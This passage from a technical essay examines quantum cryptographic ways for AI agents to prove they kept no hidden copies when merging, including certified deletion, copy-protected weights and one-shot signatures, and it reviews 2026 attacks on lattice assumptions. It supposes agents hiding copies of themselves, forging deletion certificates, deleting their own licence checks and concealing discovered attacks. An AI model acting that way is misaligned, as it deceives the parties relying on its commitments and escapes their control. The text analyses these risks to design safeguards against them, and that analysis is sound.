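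Others doubted that unpredictability is worth having. A commenter called torekp gave the example of someone about to eat a berry who realises it is poisonous. That person wants the realisation to settle the matter, and would not feel any freer if they might still eat it. In the comments on the QCRYPT talk, a reader called BLANDCorporatio found it repulsive to base a person's moral worth on "glitches", and asked whether somebody deep inside a lead planet, cut off from the freebits, would stop being an interesting person. Aaronson asked why one should call the things that make someone an individual "glitches" rather than "quirks".

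Another reader, fred, pointed out that the no-cloning theorem does not stop Apple or Google from making complicated devices that all perform the same tasks in the same way. This objection matters most for a merger, because an extremely realistic copy is dangerous to the other party whether or not it shares the original's subjective identity. Aaronson acknowledges that his idea does not require brains to meet the strong security definition for copy-protected software. So even if he were right about brains, a person could not use his idea to prove that no working imitation existed.

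### A small quantum part in a classical agent

The remaining possibility is an agent that runs mostly on ordinary computers but cannot work without a small uncopyable part. Adding a quantum device does not by itself make an agent uncopyable. In Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a system has a "clean digital abstraction layer" if an outsider can make a digital description of it without destroying it, and use that description to predict its behaviour well, apart from some random noise whose statistics are known. A computer with a quantum random number generator has such a layer. Anyone can copy its software and attach another generator. The copy will draw different numbers, but its behaviour will have the same statistics.

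The quantum part therefore has to contain something that the agent needs and cannot replace. The simplest candidate is a key. The owner encrypts the agent's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and stores the key as a copy-protected quantum state, so that two separated people cannot both decrypt the weights. But an ordinary processor can only compute with decrypted weights, so the holder has to load them into memory, and from then on they are an ordinary file that can be used without the key. A trillion weights of one byte each take up a terabyte, which can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

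Decrypting the weights one layer at a time does not help, because the model uses all its layers for every word it produces, and the holder can copy each layer while it is in memory. A tamper-proof chip could hide the weights during use, but the guarantee would then depend on the chip, and a chip that really is tamper-proof could also protect an ordinary, non-quantum key.

Programming the agent to stop unless it detects a quantum token has the same weakness as leases that rely on the official software. The holder can delete the check, and so can the agent if it is able to edit its own files.

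A better design would have the quantum part supply numbers that the network needs while it runs, such as the outputs of a copy-protected pseudorandom function. If the network always needs the same numbers, the holder can record them on the first run. If it needs different numbers each time but uses them only as a source of randomness, the holder can substitute any other random numbers. The quantum part is irreplaceable only if its outputs add to the agent's knowledge or skill. In that case it contains part of the model, and copy-protection works only if nobody can learn that part from its outputs.

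A small quantum part works better as proof of authority than as proof that no copies remain. Suppose banks and other agents accept instructions only with a signature from the agent's copy-protected signing key. Someone who copies the weights would then have an agent that thinks like the original but cannot spend its money or make promises in its name. The original agent could give up that authority by handing over the key, but this would not show that it had deleted the weights.

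### Computing inside the protected form

To protect its weights, the agent has to compute without exposing them. One way is to put the entire model in an obfuscated program unlocked by coset states, as in the construction for pseudorandom functions. The holder would see the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights.

Running an agent this way would take an enormous amount of computation. The coset states enter the program as a superposition, so the whole program has to run on a quantum computer. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it writes. The quantum computer would have to carry out all of them reversibly and then undo them. Obfuscation would add a large overhead.

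Homomorphic encryption could move most of this work back to ordinary computers. Aaronson describes a thought experiment by a former student, Andy Drucker, in which a computer simulates somebody's brain entirely in encrypted form while the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. An agent could run the same way, with its weights and memories always encrypted, if a small copy-protected program decrypted its answers.

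That program must not decrypt anything else, or the holder would use it to decrypt the weights. It must therefore decrypt a ciphertext only after checking a proof that the ciphertext is the output of the agreed model on some input. Cryptographers already divide the work this way to build obfuscation for large programs out of obfuscation for simpler ones. Only the check and the decryption would have to run in superposition. The agent could also form new memories, as long as the proof covered each change to them. The combined design would still need its own security proof, and the weights would stay hidden only as long as the homomorphic encryption remained secure.

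Even if one part of the agent couldn't be copied, the holder could still run more than one agent, because copy-protection doesn't limit how many conversations one program can serve. The holder could make a thousand copies of the encrypted files, give each a different task, and let them take turns using the quantum program. The holder could also save the agent's encrypted memories on Monday and run it again from that point on Friday.

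This is less of a problem for a proof of shutdown, because all thousand copies depend on the same quantum program and surrendering it would stop them together. The encrypted files left on the holder's disks would be useless unless somebody broke the encryption or still had the original weights. But surrendering the program would not erase what the agent had already revealed in its answers, which might be enough to train a replacement.

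## A worked case of two agents that merge and must prove they kept no copies

Suppose agents A and B have agreed on a joint successor, C. They build it together while watching each other, as Dai and Freeman proposed, and each must then show that no copy of itself remains outside C. There seems to be no published protocol for this last step. The protocol below combines published parts in a new way, and nobody has proved that the combination is secure.

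The protocol covers A's proof to B, because B's proof to A would be the same with the roles swapped. A succeeds if, after the merger, no parties outside C's control can run A, even if they pool everything they hold. To give A the best chance, suppose that both agents have large, reliable quantum computers and that the usual cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Why A cannot encode itself

A might encrypt its own program with certified deletion and plan to send B a deletion certificate later. In the eight-qubit example of the Broadbent–Islam scheme, A would choose the bases and bits, then tell B that the check qubits are numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8 and hold 0, 1, 0 and 1. A could later copy those four bits from its notes into the certificate and make up the rest, so the certificate would be valid even if A had kept the qubits or had never prepared any. Coset states have the same problem, because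 whoever chose the hidden sets can write down a string from each without measuring anything.

Someone other than the prover must therefore hold a secret about the state. In Goyal and Raizes's remote test for stored data, the client knows the hidden subspace and one of its shifts, while the server has only the state. This requirement still holds when anyone can check a certificate, because the party that prepared the state can forge a valid one.

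The protocols for classical uploads solve half of A's problem, because they would let A's machine produce a state that A cannot produce again, while B holds the trapdoor. But the trapdoor also reveals the mask that hides the encoded data, so B could read any data A hid with it.

### Letting B do the encoding

A could instead send B its program and let B encode it in a quantum state and send that state back. A would not know how to prepare the state again, so it could no longer forge a certificate. But B would have A's program in readable form. Before the merger became binding, B could run the program repeatedly with different offers to find the worst terms A would accept.

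B could also keep the file. At first, only A could have been hiding a copy of A, but now B could be hiding one too, so C would need proof from both.

### Preparing the state jointly

*Secure two-party computation* lets two parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to each other. A would input its program and a random string, and B would input another random string. The computation would add the two strings bit by bit and use the sum to choose the hidden subspaces and shifts, so neither agent would know or control the choice. It would then give A a leased program of the kind described earlier, in which coset states hide the code and an obfuscated program runs it. B would receive only a program for checking certificates.

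Protocols for computations of this kind exist, at least in theory. According to the review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* by Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2025), the first one, from 2002, tolerated cheating by up to a sixth of the participants, and a 2006 protocol tolerated any dishonest minority. Neither covers a case with two agents, where a single cheat is half the participants. In 2012 Dupuis and colleagues gave a two-party protocol that withstands a participant who departs from the instructions in any way. It relies on a quantum authentication code, which makes tampering detectable. The parties can compute on the encoded data and check the code without revealing the data.

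Without an honest majority, a protocol cannot be *fair*, so a cheating party can collect its own result and then stop before the other party gets anything. This does little harm at the encoding stage. If A takes its encoded program and stops, B refuses to merge, and no assets have changed hands.

The other problems are more serious. Joint preparation needs computational assumptions, because two standard building blocks, bit commitment and oblivious transfer, cannot have information-theoretic security even with quantum messages. B might record its side of the exchange and learn A's program years later if an assumption fails. The computation would also be enormous. At 1,024 qubits per bit, as in the earlier example, a one-terabyte model would need about eight quadrillion qubits. A hybrid agent with a small quantum part would need far fewer, if anyone could make that design work.

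The computation also has no way to verify that the program A supplied is really A. A could supply a chess program instead, delete that, and send a valid certificate. A proof of deletion therefore still requires proving what an existing AI is running, which building a new AI was meant to avoid. B could question the encoded program before accepting it as A, but a good imitation would pass.

### Using a third party

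A trusted third party could do the encoding with much less computation. It would take A's program, prepare the states, give them to A, and give B the means to check a certificate. A would have to trust it to keep the program from B and to destroy the third party's readable copy, and B would have to trust it to keep the description of the states from A. The third party cannot prove that it has destroyed the program, because it received the program as an ordinary file.

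A third party reliable enough for this job could more simply run A on its own computers and switch A off when the merger was complete. The quantum encoding improves on this only by letting A keep running on A's own hardware until then. If A and B are the last two powers, they have no neutral party. They could build one together, as they build C, and inspect it as they go. That would settle whether A and B can trust the machine, but the machine could not find a disk that A hid before construction began.

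### What a valid certificate tells B

Suppose A moves into its encoded form on 1 March and the agents merge on 1 June. On that day, A measures its coset states and sends the results as a certificate.

Neither agent wants to delete itself first, because the other might then refuse to. C can solve this by collecting both certificates and extending the original proposal's rule for assets that one side holds back. If only A's certificate arrives, C acts just as A would have alone, and likewise for B.

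If A's certificate is valid, B learns that nobody can recover A's code from the encoding of 1 March. If A had split off enough of the quantum state in April to recover the code, the certificate would almost certainly have failed. As with all such certificates, this conclusion holds only if B was not already convinced that A would cheat.

B learns nothing from the certificate about whether A kept the file it held on 28 February. The joint computation read A's program, but reading an ordinary file does not erase it. If B thought beforehand that A had a 30 per cent chance of having kept the file, it should still think so afterwards, because the certificate is equally likely to be valid whether or not A kept it. The same goes for checkpoints, the snapshots of a model's weights that developers save during training. Any distilled imitation also survives, and A could have made one as late as May.

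Somebody could also rebuild A. Hatta (2026), writing about open-source licences for artificial general intelligence, says that reconstructing a model requires its code, training data, weights, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), software tools and hardware configuration. Hatta wants licences to rest on *reproducible builds*, which guarantee that anyone with the declared inputs can rebuild a system bit for bit. Such a guarantee would be a serious problem for an agent that has promised to disappear, since anyone with the inputs could bring it back. Even an inexact rerun might produce an agent with much the same goals.

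### An agent that was never in readable form

The earlier copy would not exist if A had been in protected form from the start, but current training methods rule this out. During training, the computer repeatedly reads the network's weights, works out which small changes would reduce the error on a batch of examples, and writes the new values back. The weights are ordinary numbers throughout, so by the time an agent can take part in a protocol, readable copies of it have already existed.

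A developer could in principle train the network under homomorphic encryption, so that nobody saw the weights. As in the hybrid design, the decryption key would have to exist only as a quantum state that nobody could prepare twice, perhaps one made by joint computation. Surrendering that state would make every encrypted checkpoint useless.

Training a large model takes about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and homomorphic encryption would multiply the computation needed for each by thousands or more. The developer would also still have the training data and code, and could train a similar agent under another key. Encrypted training also comes too late for A and B, because somebody has already been able to read their weights.

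### States that their own maker cannot copy

Anyone who knows how a coset state or BB84 state was made can copy it. *Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (Zhandry, 2017) defines an alternative called quantum lightning. Anyone can make a "bolt", a quantum state with a classical serial number, but nobody, including the bolt's maker, can make two valid bolts with the same number.

The maker starts with a public hash function H that maps many inputs to each output. Finding a *collision*, a pair of different inputs with the same output, must be infeasible. As in the classical upload described earlier, the maker computes H on a superposition of all inputs and measures the output. The result y is the serial number, and the measurement leaves an equal superposition of all the inputs that H maps to y.

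Since y is random, a maker using 256-bit outputs would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to get the same y again. No other way of copying the state can work either, because anyone with two copies could measure both and would almost certainly find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output.

A forger could measure a bolt, get a single input x, and copy x as often as they liked. Checking a bolt therefore requires distinguishing the superposition from a single string, and for typical hash functions there is probably no efficient way to do this. Zhandry proposed a function that allowed such a check, but its security rested on a new assumption. According to *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* (2022), Roberts showed in 2021 that the construction was insecure. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* by Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) gave the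 first lightning with a security proof from widely studied assumptions.

Lightning would not make A's program unique. A bolt is unique because a measurement picked its contents at random, whereas A's weights are particular numbers that training produced. Anyone who has those numbers can attach them to a second bolt with a different serial number, and the second agent will work as well as the first. *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* also defines a typed version of lightning, in which the maker chooses a string to serve as the bolt's type. A could use a fingerprint of its program as the type, but that would not stop anyone from copying the program.

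### A key that can sign only once

Lightning is more useful for something whose contents don't matter, such as a signing key, which can be any random object as long as others can recognise its signatures. So even if A cannot show that it has no copies, it may be able to show that no copy can sign for it.

*One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) defines a scheme in which a signer makes a classical public key and a quantum secret key. The signer can sign any one message, and signing destroys the secret key. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can produce a public key and valid signatures on two different messages under it. The attacker may make the keys itself, so the definition covers a dishonest signer.

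For example, suppose that H maps 0010, 0101, 1000 and 1111 to the same output y, and maps no other inputs to y. The public key is y, and the secret key is an equal superposition of the four strings. A signature on a bit is any string that starts with that bit and hashes to y.

To sign 0, the signer measures the first qubit. If the result is 0, the signer measures the other qubits and publishes the string, say 0101. If the result is 1, the state is now a superposition of 1000 and 1111. The signer then measures whether the state is the original key. The answer is yes half the time, but either way the first qubit is again equally likely to give 0 or 1, so the signer can try again. Getting 0 takes two attempts on average.

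After publishing 0101, the signer would need 1000 or 1111 to sign 1 as well. Either one would form a collision with 0101, and nobody can feasibly find a collision. Longer messages use a separate key for each bit.

Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme makes it possible to test the original key, which ordinary hash functions don't allow. A secret permutation scrambles the input. The first part of the result is the hash y, and the rest selects a string from a random coset that belongs to y. *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (2026) explains that one can then test a key by checking that its strings belong to the right set, rotating every qubit into the other basis, and checking membership in the partner set. Two states that both passed would yield two different signatures, so nobody can copy the key.

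In 2020, Amos and colleagues published a security proof for an earlier scheme, using black boxes in place of real programs. They retracted the proof because of a fatal error, although nobody found an attack on the scheme. Shmueli and Zhandry avoided the problem by giving each hash value an independent coset. This let them show that breaking their scheme is no easier than finding a collision in a random function that sends two inputs to each output, which is known to be hard. They also proved that a version with real programs is secure, assuming LWE and a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation.

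*Signature tokens*, which let their holder sign one message for an issuer, are an older and weaker tool. In *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures* (Ben-David and Sattath, 2023), the holder signs 0 by measuring the token in one basis and 1 by measuring it in the other. Someone with three tokens can sign at most three messages.

But the issuer can make as many tokens as it likes. *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (Genovese and Stambler, 2025) gives this as a reason not to use tokens for delegating votes, since everyone would have to trust that nobody had issued the same vote twice. In the merger, a token A issued to itself would therefore prove nothing to B. A token issued to A by a bank would limit what A could sign, as long as the bank issued no others.

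### Handing over authority

With one-shot signatures, the merger could go as follows:

1. Well before the merger, A makes a key pair and registers the public key with everyone who holds or controls its assets. They agree to act only on instructions signed under that key or under a key that it has named as its replacement.
2. Once A and B have built C, it makes a key pair of its own and sends A the public key.
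3. A signs a message that passes all its authority to C's key. Signing destroys A's key.
4. C shows this signature to the asset holders, who check it and from then on obey only C.

All the messages are classical, so the asset holders need no quantum equipment.

A also has to give instructions before the merger, but a one-shot key signs only once. Amos and colleagues solve this by including the next public key in each signature. A signs "pay 5 to the power company" together with the public key of a fresh pair, and uses the fresh pair for its next instruction. A signature is then a chain back to the registered key, and it grows with every instruction. In their *ordered signatures*, each link also has a number that must be higher than the one before. A can prove it has destroyed its signing key by signing a last message with the number infinity.

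A hidden copy of A from before the merger has A's memories but not A's quantum key. A could give the copy the key, but then A could not sign the transfer to C, and B would call off the merger. A could also sign a message naming a key that the copy holds, but A could not then sign another naming C's key, so the chain cannot fork.

A might try to keep part of its assets. Amos and colleagues' *budget signatures* allow a signer with a budget of 100 to pass 30 to one key and 70 to another by signing both public keys in one message. If A has secretly passed 30 to its copy, A can no longer sign away 100. The chain A shows to C must include the split, so C can see that only 70 remains.

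A signing key can meet the standard that A's program could not. The key was a quantum state from the start, so no earlier copy can exist, and the maker itself can prove that it has given the key up.

An ordinary bank could do much the same without quantum mechanics by cancelling A's old key and recording C's. But this works only if everyone who holds assets consults the same up-to-date register. Otherwise, a hidden copy with A's classical key could sign a different transfer and show it to somebody who doesn't know the key was cancelled. A one-shot key can sign only one transfer. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) points out that checking a signature takes only the signature and the public key. The advantage is therefore greatest when A and B have no register that both trust.

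### What a hidden copy could still do

A hidden copy would keep A's goals and skills. It could make a new key under another name, earn money, and build up assets. It could also use assets that A never registered, and anything that can be operated in person without the key, such as a factory with a manual control panel.

An independent agent would then be pursuing A's goals, in addition to the agreed weight those goals have in C. The signatures reduce what A gains by cheating, because the copy starts with none of the shared resources. Whether that is enough depends on how much an agent can achieve from nothing, and B may reasonably fear that a very capable agent can achieve a lot.

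The signatures also raise a smaller version of the original problem, because everyone has to use the same hash function, and Amos and colleagues note that whoever generates it may have to destroy a secret trapdoor afterwards. Someone who kept the trapdoor might be able to sign twice, and nobody can prove that they have destroyed a classical secret. A and B could generate the function by two-party computation, so that neither held the trapdoor. The asset holders would then have to trust only that the two had not colluded.

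A must also keep its key intact until it signs. In *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, Huang, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 scheme needs a lot of quantum memory, and give schemes with much smaller keys. A can also replace an ageing key by making a new one and signing the new public key with the old key. If the old key decays before A does this, A permanently loses its authority and has nothing to transfer to C. The asset holders could offer a way to replace lost keys, but a hidden copy could then claim that its key was lost and ask for another.

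| Step | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A encodes itself | nothing, since A can write a valid certificate from its notes | – |
| B encodes A | A cannot forge a certificate | B neither misuses nor keeps A's program |
| A and B prepare the state jointly | A cannot forge a certificate, and B has not seen the program | computational assumptions, large quantum computers on both sides, and that A supplied its real program |
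| A third party encodes A | the same | the third party is honest and destroys its readable copy |
| A sends a valid certificate | nobody can recover A's code from that encoding | indistinguishability obfuscation; says nothing about earlier copies, checkpoints or imitations |
| A developer trains an agent entirely under encryption | no readable copy ever existed | a key that nobody can duplicate, and that nobody trains a similar agent |
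| A makes a lightning bolt | no second bolt has the same serial number | LWE and strong indistinguishability obfuscation; does not protect the program |
| A bank issues A a signature token | A can sign only one message with it | computational assumptions, and that the bank issues no extra tokens |
| A signs its authority over to C with a one-shot key | no copy of A can sign for the registered assets | LWE and strong indistinguishability obfuscation, that nobody kept the trapdoor, and that asset holders obey only signatures |

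## The mathematical assumptions and how they fared in 2026

Most of the guarantees in the merger protocol hold only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and in 2026 AI systems found faster algorithms for several problems close to them. How much this matters varies, because the schemes in this field assume very different things:

| Assumption | Schemes that need it |
|---|---|
| none beyond quantum mechanics | Broadbent and Islam's certified deletion with one-time keys; the uncloneable bit and its extension to long messages; leases of password checkers and other compute-and-compare programs |
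| any secure encryption scheme of the right type | Bartusek and Khurana's certified deletion; one method of leasing decryption keys |
| LWE | Dual-Regev leased keys; certified deletion with a classical upload; proofs of no intrusion for stored data |
| indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) that withstands quantum computers, often together with LWE | most copy-protection; leased programs with certified deletion; one-shot signatures |

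The one-time deletion scheme and the uncloneable bit are secure against any algorithm. They would remain secure even if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Some key-leasing schemes come close to needing no computational assumption. *Functional Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* leases keys that reveal only a chosen function of a message, and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard for quantum computers to reverse. This assumption is weaker than the hardness of LWE, which implies it.

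### Plain and structured LWE

In LWE the attacker has to find the secret solution of noisy linear equations whose coefficients form a table of random numbers. In plain LWE every entry is independent. To save space, practical systems use tables in which one row determines several others. For example, if the first row is (3, 1, 4, 2), the next three are (−2, 3, 1, 4), (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3). Each row shifts the previous one a place to the right and moves its last number to the front with the sign reversed.

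A table made of one such block gives Ring-LWE, and a k-by-k grid of blocks gives Module-LWE of rank k. The US standards agency NIST published ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard, in 2024. Its smallest version uses a 2-by-2 grid of blocks with 256 rows each, which needs 1,024 random numbers, whereas a plain table of the same size would need 262,144.

The theorems on uncloneable cryptography mostly assume plain LWE. Dual-Regev leases rely on it, as does the work of Pham, Phan and colleagues (2026), who redesigned leased keys to be more efficient and to be returned through classical messages. A scheme can still depend on structured versions of LWE through one of its components. Bartusek and Khurana's deletion scheme can use any encryption scheme to encrypt its list of bases, so anyone who chooses ML-KEM relies on Module-LWE. The homomorphic encryption in proofs of no intrusion can rest on plain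 LWE, but the software libraries for it mostly use Ring-LWE because it is much faster.

### Obfuscation against quantum attackers

The best-founded construction of iO fails against a quantum computer. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) derives iO from four assumptions. A quantum computer could break the one about bilinear groups, which are related to the elliptic curves used in ordinary web encryption.

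The usual replacement is a version of LWE in which the attacker also receives hints, extra numbers that depend on the secret. An obfuscated program has to contain something like these hints because its user must be able to decrypt the output and nothing else, but it is hard to show that they don't reveal more. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) reports that researchers introduced these assumptions specifically for iO and that attacks have since broken several of them. Some of the counterexamples exploit choices that the assumption permits but the obfuscator need not make, so the scheme may still be secure, but it no longer has a security proof.

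Another candidate, *evasive LWE*, is roughly the assumption that certain hints are harmless whenever a simpler test finds nothing wrong. It supports only weaker relatives of iO, such as the obfuscation of programs that reject every input. It is also not *falsifiable*, meaning that no efficient procedure could confirm a claimed break. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presented attacks on several versions, including the first on versions where all the random choices behind the hints are public.

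*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists another candidate, from 2025, whose security depends on the hardness of both a new problem, Equivocal LWE, and the older NTRU problem. NTRU is a structured lattice problem, so this candidate may be exposed to the kind of algorithm that Anthropic published in November.

Barhoush and colleagues conclude that it is still unknown whether quantum-resistant iO for general programs can be built from standard assumptions. They also call such iO the main known route to copy-protecting software. Obfuscators for quantum programs also lack a security proof from standard assumptions, because their existing proofs treat part of the construction as a black box.

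Obfuscation is also too slow to be practical. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer one, Diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. Copy-protection, the part of the theory that an uncopyable agent would depend on most, is therefore the least secure.

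### A claimed attack on plain LWE

In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services announced *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. The attacker in this problem receives many quantum states of the form

(|0⟩|x⟩ + |1⟩|x + s⟩)/√2,

with a new random number x each time, and has to find the fixed shift s. Addition wraps round at some large number N. Measuring such a state directly gives x or x + s but never both, so it reveals nothing about s.

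In 2002 Oded Regev showed that an algorithm for this problem would also solve a standard lattice problem, and later work connected a variant to plain LWE. If Simon had been right, Dual-Regev leases, classical uploads and proofs of no intrusion would all have lost the hardness assumption they rely on. The fastest earlier algorithms for the problem do not threaten these schemes. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that Regev's method turns a lattice of dimension n into a problem in which N has about n² digits, and at that size these algorithms take time exponential in n.

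Within days another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, had found a gap in one of Simon's lemmas. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, then proved that the algorithm itself cannot work. A standard first step turns each state into a single qubit with a known random label k, and s affects only the qubit's phase, an angle proportional to ks/N. Gupte and colleagues showed that Simon's algorithm would produce almost the same output given only the leading third of each label's digits. If the other digits are unknown, the angle is about equally likely to take any value for almost every s, so the qubit carries almost no information about s. They also published the argument in Lean.

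Simon has not withdrawn the claim. In October he replied that the refutation leaves out some measurement results that his algorithm uses to choose which states to keep. Fernandez answers that a selection that succeeds reasonably often cannot turn an exponentially small advantage into a useful one. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for LWE, then withdrew it the same month after two researchers independently found a bug in its ninth step.

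These failures don't show that LWE is hard, and a 2026 result slightly weakened plain LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps when the errors are very small compared with the modulus. Since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million, the saving over exponential time is slight.

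### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that every algorithm for it takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a proof in Lean, that refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as

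2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

multiplied by a power of the length of the input.

Many schemes in this field that use iO assume *subexponential security*. This means roughly that attacks take at least 2^(n^δ) steps for some, possibly small, δ above zero. It sounds similar to the hypothesis, but no scheme in this field assumes the hypothesis itself. Some of the schemes' proofs alter an obfuscated program one input at a time. For 100-bit inputs that means 2¹⁰⁰ alterations, so an attacker's chance of noticing any one of them has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Other proofs replace a program that recognises a hidden subspace with one that recognises a larger set. The theorem that permits this also requires subexponentially secure iO, as stated in *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025).

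The new algorithm is far too slow to contradict an assumption like that. For a million variables, with the hidden constant set to 1, its exponent is about 970,000. An assumption with δ = 0.9 rules out algorithms with exponents only up to 250,000, and one with δ = 0.5 only up to 1,000. Fortnow points out that subexponential algorithms for all problems with easily checked solutions would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new result isn't close to that. Translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the gain disappears, so the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, for example.

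Structured LWE is partly an exception, because its repeating rows allow a compact translation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, uses the methods behind the refutation to derive an attack on Ring-LWE. The attack is subexponential if the secret consists of 0s and 1s and the errors come from a very narrow range, but it would beat existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

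### Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it takes about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps for blocks of n rows and rank k, where poly(k) is some fixed power of k. For a fixed rank this is *quasi-polynomial*, which is slower than any fixed power of n but far faster than exponential. With every constant ignored and k = 1, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 2²⁵⁶ for n = 65,536. Enlarging the blocks 256 times only quadruples the exponent, whereas an exponential attack's exponent would grow about 256 times.

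The constants and the rank make the attack useless at present. CIRG, several of whose members had seen the results two weeks earlier, estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Known attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises companies that use the standards to do nothing for now. Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two standards, according to a statement to Reuters quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) goes further, saying that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Aaronson had asked years earlier why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem.

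Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that other results in the release strengthen these systems' theoretical foundations, and regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. This also supports the security of Dual-Regev leases and the other schemes that assume only plain LWE.

Plain LWE is the extreme case of Module-LWE in which each block is a single number and the rank is as large as the whole table. An algorithm whose running time is exponential in a power of the rank is therefore impractical against plain LWE. A version whose running time grew only slowly with the rank might break plain LWE too. CIRG expects improvements soon, though it doesn't predict one of this kind.

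Proofs that need subexponential security against quantum computers can no longer rely on low-rank Module-LWE over these rings, because for every δ > 0, a quasi-polynomial attack takes fewer than 2^(n^δ) steps once n is large enough. Designers of iO candidates will have to avoid this assumption.

### Breaks before and after deletion

Under Bartusek and Khurana's scheme, which has everlasting security, a file that Bob deletes in 2035 stays safe even if somebody breaks the encryption in 2040, but not if Bob can break it in 2030.

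An early warning like November's is therefore unusually valuable, because Alice can ask Bob to delete the quantum ciphertext while the attack is still impractical, check his certificate, and send the file again under a different encryption. With an ordinary ciphertext, a warning comes too late, since an attacker may already have stored a copy. Alice could also use two kinds of encryption at once, so that Bob would have to break both. CIRG recommends such combinations, but the alternatives also have problems. Fernandez reports estimates that recovering a key of Classic McEliece, a system that uses error-correcting codes, would take between 2⁸⁹ and 2¹²⁸ operations per run of the main computation. These estimates depend on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys.

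Classical uploads and leased keys lack everlasting security, so they still depend on LWE after the data is deleted or the key is returned. Copy-protection has to hold for as long as the program is worth copying, and a one-shot signature has to hold for as long as anyone accepts the old public key. In the merger, a hidden copy of A that learned to find collisions could sign a second transfer of A's authority.

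A deletion certificate's value depends on when the prover could first break the scheme, which may be before the attack is published. Anthropic shared its results with members of CIRG on 16 November and published them on 30 November. If the attack had been practical, a certificate from anyone who knew of it in those two weeks would have been worthless, and the verifier could not have known. An agent that is good at mathematics might also find such an attack by itself and not disclose it.

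## Hardware and experiments so far

Even if every assumption holds, the schemes need machines that can keep qubits intact long enough. In the simplest schemes, the parties handle one qubit at a time, which laboratories can already do well, but storing the qubits is hard. Copy-protection also requires the holder to have an error-corrected quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

| Scheme | What the sender does | What the holder does | How long the qubits must last |
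|---|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion with BB84 states | prepares single qubits | measures single qubits | until the holder reads or deletes the message |
| Uncloneable encryption with Pauli states | prepares single qubits | measures single qubits | until the key arrives |
| Leased decryption keys | prepares superpositions of whole keys | runs the decryption program in superposition | for the length of the lease |
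| One-shot signatures | nothing | runs obfuscated programs in superposition | until the holder signs |
| Copy-protected programs | prepares coset states | runs obfuscated programs in superposition | for as long as the holder uses the program |

### Storing qubits

The usual measure of storage is the coherence time, which is roughly how long the phase relation between the |0⟩ and |1⟩ parts of a superposition takes to fade to 37 per cent of its original strength.

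*Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews one of the best materials, a crystal of yttrium orthosilicate containing europium ions. The europium nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and stray magnetic fields make them drift out of step. Experimenters apply a magnetic field at which small disturbances hardly affect the nuclei, and send a control pulse every tenth of a second to reverse the drift. In 2015 this produced a coherence time of about six hours, which Sa and colleagues call the longest for any material. However, *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 18 hours for the same crystal.

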